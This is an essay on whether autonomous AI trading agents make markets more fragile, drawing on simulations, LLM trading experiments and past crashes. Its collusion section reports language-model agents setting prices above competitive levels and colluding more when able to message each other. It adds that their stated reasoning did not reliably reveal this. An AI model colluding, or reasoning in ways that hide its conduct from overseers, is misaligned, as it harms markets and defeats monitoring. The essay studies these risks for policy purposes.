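The share of the market that agents manage is an assumption, set at 5% in the main case and varied from 1% to 15%. Five percent of the US stock market is many times the $344.6 billion under advice at the largest digital advice platform that Kohli cites. In a survey of 938 American investors in March 2026, 62% said they used AI tools for investment decisions, but consulting a chatbot is very different from letting it run a portfolio.

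The main result is that the tail loss grew as agents managed more of the market. The tail loss is the five-day market fall, due only to the agents' own trading, that is exceeded 1% of the time. It was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. Volatility hardly changed. In one ten-year run, it was 19.5% a year without agents and 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market, so a supervisor watching only volatility would have missed the effect.

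### Two machines, neither with a person in charge

To find out how much of this came from the way agents operate, Kohli compared them with a traditional robo-adviser that used exactly the same views about shares. The agents check every account every day. The robo-adviser reviews each account and its risk limits only once every 21 trading days, and it ignores small departures from the target portfolio. Its reviews are staggered, so it checks about 5% of accounts on any one day and about a quarter during a five-day crash.

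The agents' tail losses were 1.47 to 1.90 times the robo-adviser's, depending on how much of the market the agents managed. These ratios are imprecise because each comes from only three simulation runs. At a 5% market share, the estimate was 1.82, give or take 0.79, so the true ratio in the simulation could be anywhere from just above 1 to about 2.6.

Neither system has a human decision-maker, so comparing them does not measure what happens when people are removed. Nobody at the robo-adviser approves trades, questions forecasts or contacts companies. The systems differ in how often the software acts and how many accounts it acts on at once. A supervisor who recorded only whether a person approves each trade would give both the same score, although one produced considerably larger tail losses.

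The only human behaviour in the simulation is that clients consult their agents more after a big market move. After a day without any movement, 10% of clients consult their agent, compared with 55% after a move of three standard deviations. An agent revises its choice of shares only when its client consults it, so this behaviour is one of the reasons the agents trade at the same time. It does not affect the robo-adviser.

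Autonomy may still matter indirectly by making daily checks practical, since no firm could employ enough people to review a million portfolios every day. But a firm that automates the checks could still run them monthly, or on different days for different clients. To isolate the effect of people, a simulation would need a third system that checks every account daily but waits for a person to approve each sale, with delays and refusals modeled on those of real reviewers.

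### Why one dominant model did not increase market-wide selling

Tail losses did not rise, however, when more clients shared a model provider, and if anything they fell slightly. When agents held strong views, tail losses at a 5% market share were 2.05% if every agent's view was independent and 1.44% if all agents used a single provider.

This is partly because an agent usually buys one share by selling another. If all the agents make the same trade, they buy the first share and sell the second, but they don't sell the market as a whole. The risk overlays do sell the whole market, because they cut every holding at the same time.

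The slight fall comes from how the simulation sets prices. Suppose agents have already bought one unit of share A and sold one unit of share B, and the overlays then sell half a unit of each. Under the square-root rule, the two prices drop by an average of 0.26. Without the earlier trades they would drop by 0.71, because the first sales in an untouched market move the price most. If every sale moved the price equally, the drop would be 0.5 in both cases. When Kohli tested such a rule, the apparent benefit of concentration mostly disappeared.

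Concentration did matter when one provider's model was wrong. Kohli fed a false pessimistic signal to one provider's agents for five days. The market fell by up to 1.05% if that provider served 80% of clients, and by 0.19% if it served 10%. When every provider's agents received the false signal, the market fell by a little over 1.2% however the clients were divided. Having several providers therefore protects against an error in one provider's model, but not against a false signal that misleads all the models.

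### Replaying 2020

Kohli also estimated how agents would have affected actual share prices in seven periods of market stress. In the crash of early 2020, the 20 companies' shares fell by 39.7%. With agents managing 10% of the market, the shares would have fallen by about 48%, roughly 8.6 percentage points more. The same agents would have deepened the 1998 fall by 2.5 percentage points and the 2011 fall by 1.8.

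The results were different in the slow declines of 2008 and 2022. In 2008, agents sold early, which made the market fall sooner, then bought again as volatility eased, before the market reached its lowest point. The final low was about 1.5 points shallower with agents than without them. In 2022, agents made no clear difference.

The 2020 prices already reflect any selling by real funds' overlays, so the replay adds agents to a crash that automated selling may have helped to cause. The simulation also leaves out anyone who would deliberately trade against the agents. A hedge fund that expected them to sell might wait to buy at lower prices, which would limit the fall. It might instead sell before they did, as Flo would, which would deepen the fall.

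### An index of fragility

A supervisor can't see clients' portfolios or the settings of their overlays. Kohli therefore proposes a fragility index that needs only the agents' combined net orders, public share prices and an estimate of price impact:

Fragility index = 10,000 × Y × σ × √q / (1−k)

Here σ is the market's daily volatility, q is how widely the agents' combined net orders swing from day to day as a share of normal trading volume, and Y is a measure of price impact that brokers already estimate. The factor of 10,000 converts the result into hundredths of a percentage point. If daily volatility is 1.2%, Y is 1 and the agents' net orders typically swing by 1% of volume, the index is about 12 before any feedback. Swings of 4% of volume would double it to 24.

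To test the index, Kohli simulated 240 economies for five years each, varying the numbers of agents, providers, overlays and so on. Kohli used 160 of the economies to fit a model that forecast tail losses in the second half of a run from the index in the first half, then tested it on the other 80. The index explained 56% of the variation in tail losses (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 23% for the agents' share of the market, 12% for the similarity of their views and none for the concentration of providers.

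The average correlation between agents' trades explained only 1%, although it seems to be exactly what the FSB wants to know. Like the Lakonishok–Shleifer–Vishny measure, this correlation does not account for trade size.

The index's forecasts were just as accurate without the loop gain. Even when the simulation had universal overlays and no square-root rule, the estimated gain reached only 0.06, far below the 0.8 in the worked example. A gain of 0.06 would turn a 2% fall into about 2.1%. In this simulated market, then, most of the damage comes from agents all selling at once in response to outside news, and little comes from selling that triggers more selling. The estimate may be too low, because it includes only agents' reactions to the previous day's price and would miss sales that take longer to build up.

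The test also favors the index, because the same simulator produced both the forecasts and the outcomes. It shows that the index works in markets that behave like Kohli's. Finding out whether it works elsewhere would require real data on agents' combined orders, which nobody yet collects at scale. The calculation requires only totals, so firms could add up their clients' orders under encryption and give supervisors the sum without revealing any client's trades.

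### Slower and more varied machines

The last part of the study tests ways to make the agents safer. Each row shows the change in tail losses when agents manage 5% of the market, with a margin of error at 95% confidence.

| Change | Effect on tail losses |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers in place of one dominant one | No change (±5%) |
| Much more personalised forecasts | +6% (±3%) |
| Large random errors added to each agent's forecasts | +12% (±4%) |
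| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6%) |
| Different overlay settings for different clients | −52% (±6%) |
| A limit on agents' daily trading once their net orders pass 20% of volume | −35% (±4%) |
| The previous three together | −63% (±4%) |

The margins reflect only chance variation between runs of the simulation, not the possibility that the simulation is wrong about real markets. But the 63% cut stayed between 59% and 70% when Kohli repeated the test under 14 other sets of assumptions, including different rules for price impact and universal overlays. Clients' risk-adjusted returns did not measurably fall.

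The best remedy depended on the type of overlay. Where every agent had a volatility target, giving agents different settings cut tail losses by 65%, and slower trading cut them by 19%. Volatility targets respond mostly to turbulence from outside, which every agent sees at the same time, and slower trading doesn't change what they see. Where every agent had a drawdown rule, slower trading cut tail losses by 34%, while different settings made no clear difference. Clients with different mixes of shares and cash reach a 15% loss on different days anyway.

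These three changes partly substitute for human reviewers without adding a person. Slower execution supplies the delay that a reviewer might have provided, varied settings provide some of the variety that comes from differing judgement, and the limit on trading is a crude substitute for a reviewer's refusal. No setting can supply knowledge from outside the data, so a false story that misled every model would still cause selling, though the three changes together roughly halved the damage in the test with false pessimism.

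They may also be more practical than hiring reviewers. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in her June 2026 speech *Agents of change* that relying on a human in the loop for everything AI agents do would probably be unrealistic, according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. Brunnermeier would keep people involved in another way, by dividing markets into segments so that a human fallback survives.

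Firms may be reluctant to slow their trading systems voluntarily. In the game with two funds, a fund that spread its sales over five days while its rival sold at once would get the worse price. Kohli's agents do not compete to sell first, and the simulation slows all of them together. Slowing them also lowers their clients' trading costs. A real firm could be sure that its competitors would slow down too only if a regulator or an exchange imposed the same limits on them.

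## Whether AI traders act more alike than people do

Kohli set the simulated agents' level of agreement using a figure from experiments with real language models. Such experiments are the main evidence for the second premise, that automated systems at different firms respond alike. But the FSB's argument holds only if AI traders also act more alike than the people they replace.

An experiment can directly test whether AI traders act more alike than people do only if it gives both the same task. Among the main experiments, a study by Federal Reserve economists and a rerun of a 2008 laboratory market do this. Most of the others compare AI models with each other or with theory, so they can show how much the models agree but not whether people would agree less.

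### Less herding than London professionals

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2026) repeats an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino ran with 32 finance professionals in London and published in 2009. Participants trade one asset that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. Each participant gets a private signal, white for good or blue for bad, which is right 70% of the time. They can also see the price and all earlier trades.

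Before each trade, every participant states what they would do after a white signal and after a blue one. A participant who would buy on white and sell on blue is using their own information, while one who would buy on either because others have been buying is herding.

The experiment has two versions. In one, the market maker knows that there is news about the asset, so the price already reflects everything that earlier trades reveal, and copying earlier traders is never profitable. In the other, the market maker thinks there is only a 15% chance of news and moves the price slowly. A run of purchases can then leave the asset too cheap, which makes copying the buyers profitable.

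The AI figures below are averages for four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro.

| Share of decisions | People, market maker knows | AI, market maker knows | People, market maker unsure | AI, market maker unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed own signal | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Followed it for one colour, no trade for the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Herded | 5% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
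| Traded against the trend | 9% | 9% | 2% | 0% |
| Other, mostly refusing to trade | 21% | 0% | 20% | 0% |

None of the models herded in either version. The professionals rarely did either, so AI had little room to do better. Hansen and Lee had to estimate the human herding figures by simulation because the original paper lacked the necessary detail. The models also differed widely, which can't be seen from the averages. When the market maker knew there was news, Llama 3 followed its signal in 98% of decisions and Claude 3.5 in only 37%, less often than the professionals.

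The agents avoided herding partly by making a mistake. In one session there had been four purchases and one sale, and the price was 62. A Claude 3.7 agent calculated that the asset was worth 70 if its signal was white and 30 if it was blue, so it would buy on white and sell on blue. It ignored what it could have inferred about other traders' signals from the earlier trades. A trader who knows there is news should multiply the odds of a high value by about 2.3 for each purchase beyond the number of sales. Three extra purchases turn even odds into about 11.5 to 1. A blue signal cuts this to about 5 to 1, which makes the asset worth 83, so the agent should have bought on either signal.

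The same mistake explains why some agents traded against the trend. An agent that never values the asset above 70 will sell once the price passes 70, whatever its signal, and so will every other agent that uses the same shortcut. Under the experiment's definitions this is the opposite of herding, but in a real market it could look a lot like synchronised selling.

Hansen and Lee also told the agents when herding would be profitable. The agents then herded in 47% of decisions when the market maker was unsure, and their expected profit per decision rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. The professionals had no such help, so there is no human figure for comparison. The result still matters because firms that tune their agents for profit will want them to use the information in other people's trades. In simulations of 100 rounds, these better-informed agents usually brought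 the price to the true value faster. The final price was within 0.13 of the true value in three-quarters of the runs. In the worst run, it was wrong by 99.99 because bad signals had started a cascade.

Another test changed only the colours. When green meant good and red meant bad, the agents did about as well as before. When Hansen and Lee swapped the two, Claude 3.5 got every decision backwards, selling on good news and buying on bad. Llama 3 sometimes bought on either signal, while Nova Pro mostly traded correctly and Claude 3.7 behaved much as before. In a market full of Claude 3.5 agents, all of them would have made the same mistake without copying one another. Using several models would have helped in this case.

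Haoyang Liu, in a conference discussion of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, asked what would count as private information for a real AI trader, since almost everything it can read is public. This seems the most serious objection to applying the result to markets, because the experiment defines herding as ignoring private information. Liu also noted that the human results date from before 2009, and that the better comparison may be with people who use AI.

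### Bubbles in a laboratory market

Copying is only one way of acting alike. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested whether AI traders drive prices away from an asset's true value as people do. They reran a 2008 experiment by Hommes and colleagues in which six people advise pension funds by forecasting a share's price over 50 rounds. A bank account pays 5% a round and the share pays an average dividend of 3, so the share is worth 3/0.05 = 60. The forecasts themselves set the price:

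Price = (average forecast for the next round + 3) / 1.05

The price is 60 if everyone forecasts 60 and about 98 if everyone forecasts 100, so high forecasts nearly come true. Forecasters earn more the closer their forecasts are to the actual price, so they have a reason to predict each other's forecasts. They can't communicate, and they don't know the price formula or how many others are taking part.

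Saxena and colleagues ran this experiment with 15 language models, usually with six copies of one model in each market. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three rounds. The table shows the results for the people and six of the models.

| Forecasters | Markets with a bubble | Average highest price | Rounds from start of bubble to peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 of 6 | 790 | 15.6 |
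| Qwen3-14B | 20 of 20 | 919 | 6.6 |
| o3-mini | 6 of 6 | 913 | 7.5 |
| o3 | 6 of 6 | 810 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 of 15 | 428 | 12.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 of 6 | 66 | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0 of 6 | 60 | – |

People set a low standard for avoiding bubbles here, and ten of the 15 models never formed one. But four models formed a bubble every time, and their bubbles inflated in about half the time human bubbles took.

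The researchers also split the forecast errors into a part that all six forecasters shared and a part that differed between them. Suppose two forecasters predict 108 and 112, and the price turns out to be 100. Their average forecast is off by 10, which adds 10² = 100 to the mean squared error. Each forecast is 2 away from that average, which adds 2² = 4, so nearly all of the error is shared.

For most of the models that formed bubbles, the shared part was larger, and the human markets showed a similar pattern. Six strangers who couldn't talk to each other made much the same wrong forecast because they were all watching the same price. This weakens the idea that people bring disagreement that machines lack. Six copies of Gemini-3-Flash agreed completely, but they always forecast exactly 60 and the price never moved.

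There is some evidence that models vary less than people. Hansen and Lee report that del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes found in 2025 that language models' answers varied less than people's in similar price-forecasting experiments. This nearly answers the question directly, but the models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now very old.

Mixing models did not reliably prevent bubbles. Saxena and colleagues built a market from six different models. In single-model markets, two of the six always produced bubbles and the other four never did. The mixed market produced a bubble in about half of its 50 runs, sometimes after 25 fairly quiet rounds. The shared part still made up 41% of the squared error.

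The calm models changed their behaviour when a single Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-5 Mini agent was placed among five Qwen3-14B agents. It began by forecasting 60, then switched to following the trend because its first strategy was earning too little. Gemini's written explanations included reasoning about what the other forecasters would do next. It earned an average of 536 points a round, compared with 320 for GPT-5 Mini, and its markets peaked sooner. So the finding that AI agents ignore the crowd may not hold for newer models in markets where following the crowd earns more.

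Some models seem to have been trained on text about the original experiment. All three whose prices stayed at or very near 60 (Gemini-3-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-5 Mini) could describe its main result. Saxena and colleagues doubt that this explains their findings, because no model could say how high the original bubbles had gone, and o3 formed bubbles even though it also recognised the experiment. Still, the three models might be more prone to bubbles with an asset whose correct price nobody has published.

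### Agreement between rival models

Real firms will use models from several companies, so it matters whether different models agree. Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between a share's price and its estimated value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views. They averaged five answers per scenario. They then worked out how much each model usually traded for a given price gap and subtracted that from its average answer. If a model usually buys 10 shares when the price is $20 too low but buys 14 in one such scenario, the remainder is 4.

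Across the 21 possible pairs of models, the residuals were more strongly correlated when the two models scored higher on general tests of ability. Having the same developer had no measurable effect. Averaging the answers of many models could reduce the variance of the residuals only to 0.010, about half the 0.021 for a single model. By the variance formula, these models would count as at most about two independent traders, however many were used.

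The link with ability is less certain than it looks. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model can affect many of the data points. Weaker models may also give more random answers, which would lower their correlations even if their underlying views were the same. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies. If the seven came from that list, only three pairs shared a maker, too few to rule out an effect from having the same maker. Ross and colleagues also cite a study outside finance of more than 350 language models, which found about 60% agreement on wrong answers and traced it to shared architectures.

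Nobody gave the 64 scenarios to people, so there is no direct human comparison for the models' correlation of almost 0.5. The herding of pension fund managers in the 1980s implies a correlation of 0.003, but those managers differed in their clients, information and mandates. Professionals who all read the same 64 descriptions might have agreed closely too. The leftovers also include responses to trends and analysts' views, some of which may be sensible.

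In the same paper's simulated market, the models that traded the most per dollar of mispricing kept the price closest to the true value. With a mixture of ordinary commentary, every order pushed the price in the right direction. The misleading commentary raised pricing errors to five to seven times the baseline, and the share of orders in the right direction fell to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet had the highest ability scores of the models listed. The commentary told agents to trade on a lower value, so Sonnet may have done worst because it was better at following instructions, even misleading ones.

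### Copying what is on the page

Analysts' reports are a more ordinary source of shared opinion. *Fin-Bias* (2026) tests how far they influence language models' investment ratings. The researchers gave models reports with and without the analyst's own rating, then replaced the rating in the first sentence with a fake one and left the analysis in place. According to Ren and colleagues, the models largely copied whatever rating the report contained, even the fake one.

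If many firms' agents read the same broker's report, they may therefore adopt the same view without any contact with each other. That view may also be a poor one, because analysts' ratings are known to be systematically biased. *Fin-Bias* does not use them as a measure of the right answer for that reason. People follow analysts too, and the experiment doesn't show whether they do so more or less than the models.

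Language models also seem to share some investment preferences. Ren and colleagues describe a study in which most models favoured technology stocks, large companies and bets against the trend, and stuck to their first judgement as contrary evidence built up. In another study, LiveTradeBench, the models traded in distinct and stable styles. Both findings could be true, since investors with different styles can still own too much of the same few companies.

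In the simulated stock market of Lopez-Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, similar prompts produced correlated behaviour, according to Ren and colleagues. This suggests that firms could make their agents act less alike by giving them different instructions, but changing an agent's personality may not be enough. In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran 32 agents through a year of share prices and told half of them that they tended to follow the majority. Every ten trading days, each agent could switch between trading on price patterns and trading on company accounts.

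The instruction made agents measurably more likely to join the majority in only one of the four models tested, and with four tests, that result could be due to chance. An instruction to dislike losses worked in all four. Hansen and Lee similarly found that agents told to act like a human driven partly by greed and fear still didn't herd. A firm that writes its own persona for a popular model may get less variety than it expects.

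### Copying less but agreeing more

The agents in the Federal Reserve study ignored other traders, while those in *Fin-Bias* copied an analyst. Ren and colleagues note that the settings differ and that nobody has tested which behaviour would dominate in live markets. The models may have acted on whatever the text stated most plainly, which would explain both results. The text gave the analyst's rating and the accuracy of the private signal outright, but the agents had to work out what earlier trades implied.

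Traders can also copy each other less and still agree more. Suppose 100 traders copy nobody and each act only on their own signal, which is right 70% of the time. If the signals are independent, about 70 traders will be right, and the majority will almost never be wrong. If all 100 signals come from one model processing one report, the traders will all be right together 70% of the time and all wrong together 30% of the time.

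The laboratory signals were independent by design. Real AI traders often share training data and read the same news, so the conclusions they reach privately may overlap. Hansen and Lee accept this point, and expect markets to become less correlated if AI agents rely on their own information, but more correlated if traders use AI to decide whether news is good or bad. The second effect doesn't require autonomy, because people can also follow a chatbot's judgment.

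### Collusion without shared opinions

AI traders could also act together without agreeing about what an asset is worth. In the first version of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) distinguish herding from collusion, which is strategic coordination to earn more than competition would allow.

In the simulation by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, AI traders learned to collude through reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. Such algorithms can coordinate without a common forecast or a language model's training data. For example, two market makers might each offer to buy at €99.90 and sell at €100.10. Whenever one narrows the gap to win business, the other matches it at once, and both earn less. After enough attempts, both may learn to leave the gap wide, even if they disagree completely about where the price is going.

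Experiments with language models give similar results, although many of them concern the prices of goods and not financial trading. Ren and colleagues report that GPT-4 agents quickly set prices above the competitive level, and that small changes in wording moved prices up or down. In a simulated auction, sellers colluded much more when they could message each other. Reading the agents' reasoning did not reliably reveal collusion. In one experiment, even the model whose stated reasoning best matched its behaviour kept prices above the competitive level.

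A test of whether firms' models give similar answers would therefore miss some joint behaviour, and using many different models would not necessarily prevent it. To detect it, supervisors would have to look at how firms respond to each other over time, for instance whether one market maker widens its quotes whenever another narrows them.

### How deployed traders differ

Small choices in how a firm sets up its agents could change these results considerably. Bubbles formed in all 20 markets when Qwen3-14B reasoned step by step before answering, and in none of 40 when the researchers turned that feature off. With the feature still off, encouraging the model to look for accelerating trends led to bubbles in 52% of markets. A supervisor who knew only that two firms used Qwen3-14B could not have predicted whether their agents would behave alike.

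Real traders may act less alike than those in experiments because they use different data. In most of these experiments, all the agents saw the same prices and text, whereas a hedge fund may pay for satellite images or card-spending data that its rivals lack. But firms also buy from the same few news and data suppliers, so real traders may be only slightly more varied than experimental ones during a crisis, when everyone is reading the same headlines.

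Limits on losses and borrowing, by contrast, probably make traders act more alike. The forecasters in *Machine Spirits* could not receive a margin call, and no risk manager could order the agents in the Federal Reserve study to sell. Those experiments therefore leave out triggers that make firms with different opinions sell at the same time. They also give every participant equal weight, although agreement among a few very large funds may matter most in a real market.

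The experiments also replace the whole trader with a model, so they can't show what happens when a firm keeps the same model but stops requiring a person to approve its orders. To separate the effect of using a model from the effect of removing human approval, researchers could give the 64 scenarios to professionals working alone, to professionals who see a model's proposal, and to the model by itself, then compare how closely each group agrees. Researchers could make a similar comparison in live markets with the Lakonishok–Shleifer–Vishny measure, but Ren and colleagues found no study that had applied it to AI agents' trades.

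## Whether a person in the loop steadies the market

Until somebody runs such an experiment, past market breaks are the best evidence on whether people would act differently from machines, or act later than they do. Investigators have reconstructed four in enough detail to separate what software did from what people did. None involved an LLM agent, and people had some control over the trading in all four, so they are better evidence of how human control works under pressure than of how markets behave without it.

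### Portfolio insurance, October 1987

The Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by 31% in four trading days in October 1987, including 22.6% on 19 October. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which President Reagan set up to explain the crash, put much of the blame on portfolio insurance, a trading strategy related to the rule in Kohli's example that sells shares as a client's cushion shrinks. Investors following a typical model had to sell more than 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall in the market.

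Computers worked out how much to sell, but people decided whether to follow the advice. Most insurers sold share index futures, which let them sell the whole market in one trade, and dealers in a Chicago trading pit handled those sales. People were slow, and by the close on Friday 16 October the insurers had made less than $4 billion of the $12 billion or more in sales that the models called for.

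The delay did not calm the market. Selling slowly can give new buyers time to arrive, but here hedge funds, investment banks and other traders could also work out what the insurers still had to sell. Some used the time to sell first, in the hope of buying back more cheaply.

On Monday the insurers sold futures equivalent to about $4 billion of shares, over 40% of futures volume excluding trades by the pit's own market makers. That was a small fraction of the sales required under their models, so people or clogged markets were still holding sales back. One institution sold 13 batches of shares worth almost $100 million each and then stopped at about 2 p.m. Computerised arbitrage slowed at about the same time because of delays in the stock exchange's order system. The Dow recovered briefly, then lost almost 300 points in the last hour and a quarter.

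People who followed no model also sold heavily. A few mutual funds, whose customers were asking for their money back, sold about $900 million of shares that day. London was down 10% by midday, before New York had opened, although portfolio insurance was mainly an American practice. According to the "cascade theory", which *Stock Market Crashes* (1993) calls perhaps the most widely held view of the crash, the cause was the interaction of portfolio insurance with futures and computerised trading. But the falls abroad suggest that frightened people could have caused a good part of the crash without it.

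The next morning the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) stopped brokers from using its automated system for index arbitrage on their own accounts. Arbitrageurs had been buying cheap futures and selling the matching shares, which passed selling pressure on to the share market but also made them important buyers of futures. Without them, the main futures contract fell 27% in little over two hours, and the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms concluded that their absence had contributed greatly to the fall.

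Human market makers were no more dependable. WatersTechnology's *Auto-Ex Systems Hold Up Under Heavy Volume*, a trade-press report from the time, says that some may have left their phones unanswered while computers kept filling orders.

People helped to end the crisis, though mostly not by vetoing a model's trades. Before Tuesday's opening, the Federal Reserve promised to supply the financial system with liquidity. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007) describes this response as one of several steps to keep markets functioning. Investors who thought shares had become cheap also bought that morning.

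### The quantitative funds, August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, a group of hedge funds that used computer models to choose shares suffered unprecedented losses. These funds bought the shares their models ranked highly and bet against those ranked poorly, so a fall in the whole market should have done them little harm.

Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, suggest that one or more large portfolios of this kind were sold off quickly. The speed led them to think that a fund or a bank's trading desk was forced to sell, possibly because a lender demanded more collateral or the firm decided to cut its risk. Other funds lost money because they held similar positions, and they came under pressure to sell too. The published version, Khandani and Lo (2011), dates a first burst of selling to between 10:45 and 11:30 a.m. on 1 August and a longer one to the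 morning of 6 August. It adds that market makers temporarily withdrew capital starting on 8 August.

Khandani and Lo could not see the funds' trades, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same type. It lost 6.85% from 7 to 9 August and gained 5.92% on 10 August. With eight dollars of positions for every dollar of capital, the three-day loss was about 27%.

Software chose the shares, but if this account is right, people probably made the decisions that caused the damage, since lenders call in collateral and risk managers order cuts. A fund that left its model running would have recovered most of its loss on the Friday, while one whose managers cut its positions on Thursday evening would have missed the rebound. This is clear in hindsight, but on Thursday night a manager who had just lost more than a quarter of the fund's capital had good reason to think that a few more such days would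 ruin it.

### The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the CFTC, which oversees futures, investigated. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* collects their findings, including the main set, published that September.

According to those findings, a large fund company started selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. A person chose the sale and the algorithm that carried it out. The algorithm targeted 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Volume rose as other traders passed contracts back and forth, so the algorithm sold faster and finished in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of similar size, which the company carried out partly by hand, the first 75,000 contracts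 took more than five hours. A person watching the price would probably have sold more slowly this time too.

By 2:45 p.m. buyers had nearly disappeared. In 14 seconds, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's software stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. According to IFM (2011), an educational body for the futures industry, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The price then turned upwards. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credited the pause with letting buyers return. It has an interest in saying so, but the timing supports it. Five seconds is long enough for software to reassess the market but hardly long enough for a person to do so.

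The futures pause didn't apply to individual shares, where the worst disruption came later. Many market makers' systems had stopped automatically because prices had moved past preset limits, and people then decided what to do. Some quoted wider spreads, and a significant number withdrew completely. Others switched to trading by hand, but volume had risen almost tenfold and they could keep up with only a few shares. With so few real bids left, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of minutes earlier, some at a penny.

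Each firm's decision was prudent, because a market maker that can't tell whether its prices are wrong should stop quoting. But when the safeguard handed control back to people at many firms at once, almost nobody was left to trade with.

*The Flash Crash*, a study of the futures exchange's trading records, cites a survey in which over 80% of American retail advisers blamed the crash mainly on overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading. But the study found that the fastest traders did not change their behaviour much when prices fell. They never held many contracts for long, on that day or any other.

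### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician installed new software on only seven of the firm's eight order-routing servers, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and on 1 August the new system accidentally activated it. The old code no longer registered when a customer's order was complete, so it kept sending orders.

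Knight turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, had sold short another $3.15 billion, and lost more than $460 million. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up over half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10%.

People were on the loop throughout:

- **Before the opening.** Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that identified the error. They weren't designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
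- **At the opening.** Senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account. The monitoring tool relied entirely on people and didn't show them the account's limit.
- **During the repair.** Staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working. This activated the old code on those servers as well and made the problem worse.

The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to the system that sent orders. If the position grew at an even pace, an automatic block at $2 million would have triggered within a second. Knight also had a warning the previous October, when a desk traded on test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that fault but didn't consider whether its other systems needed better limits.

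One firm's malfunction shows that having a person watching can make little difference, but it is not evidence that different firms act alike.

### What the record leaves out

These episodes are a biased sample because investigators study days when something went wrong. If a trader refuses a foolish order and nothing happens, nobody writes a report, so people may have prevented other crashes without any record of it.

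The NYSE closed its trading floor on 23 March 2020 because of Covid but continued electronic trading, which allows a fairer comparison. In *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Rösch (2025) compared the exchange's shares with shares listed elsewhere and found that the NYSE's became more expensive to trade and less accurately priced. Mackintosh (2020), in *Are Designated Market Makers Better in Stressed Markets?*, was sceptical that the exchange's human market makers reduce volatility, but he was chief economist of its rival Nasdaq. The floor study seems to me the better evidence, and it suggests that skilled people add something, though floor traders do much more than approve a machine's proposals.

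People can also dismiss a machine's warning about an error. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. Hard blocks stopped $255 billion of it, and an algorithm started selling the rest. It had sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators, who fined the bank in 2024, said the trader had dismissed a pop-up with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling.

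### Trusting the machine too much, then too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine instead of doing one's own checks. In a classic experiment, reported in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer that usually alerted them to problems. When the computer missed something, students who had its help responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the instruments. Knight's staff had a similar difficulty, since their monitoring tool gave no alarm and they had to notice the problem themselves.

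Financial experiments have mostly studied the opposite mistake, ignoring good advice from a machine. Önkal and colleagues (2009) gave people identical advice about share prices and varied only its supposed source. People changed their forecasts more when they thought the advice came from an expert than from a statistical method. In an experiment by Filiz and colleagues (2021), a program was right 70% of the time about whether a share would rise or fall, while people guessing for themselves were right about half the time. Many ignored the program at first but used it more over 40 rounds.

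Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people lost confidence in a forecasting model after seeing it make mistakes, even when it had done better than a human forecaster. Together these results suggest that reviewers at many firms may learn to approve almost everything during calm years. If a shock then makes the models visibly wrong, those reviewers may all stop trusting them in the same week. None of these experiments tested whether people at different firms override their models at the same time, which is what matters for correlation risk.

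### The debate among officials in 2026

Sarah Breeden told the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra in June 2026 that having a human in the loop for "all agent actions" was probably unrealistic. She did not argue against human oversight in general, and said that more sophisticated arrangements for governance and accountability might be needed.

A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each order can approve 960 in an eight-hour day. An agent that places 10,000 orders a day would need eleven reviewers, and its orders would often be out of date by the time a reviewer approved them.

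Other officials had already expressed doubts about relying on a person in the loop. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB thought it more important for firms to keep overall accountability. Accountability gives managers a reason to set sensible limits beforehand, but it can't interrupt a sale already under way. It also applies to each firm separately, so an executive who answers only for her own firm's losses has a strong reason to sell before the others do.

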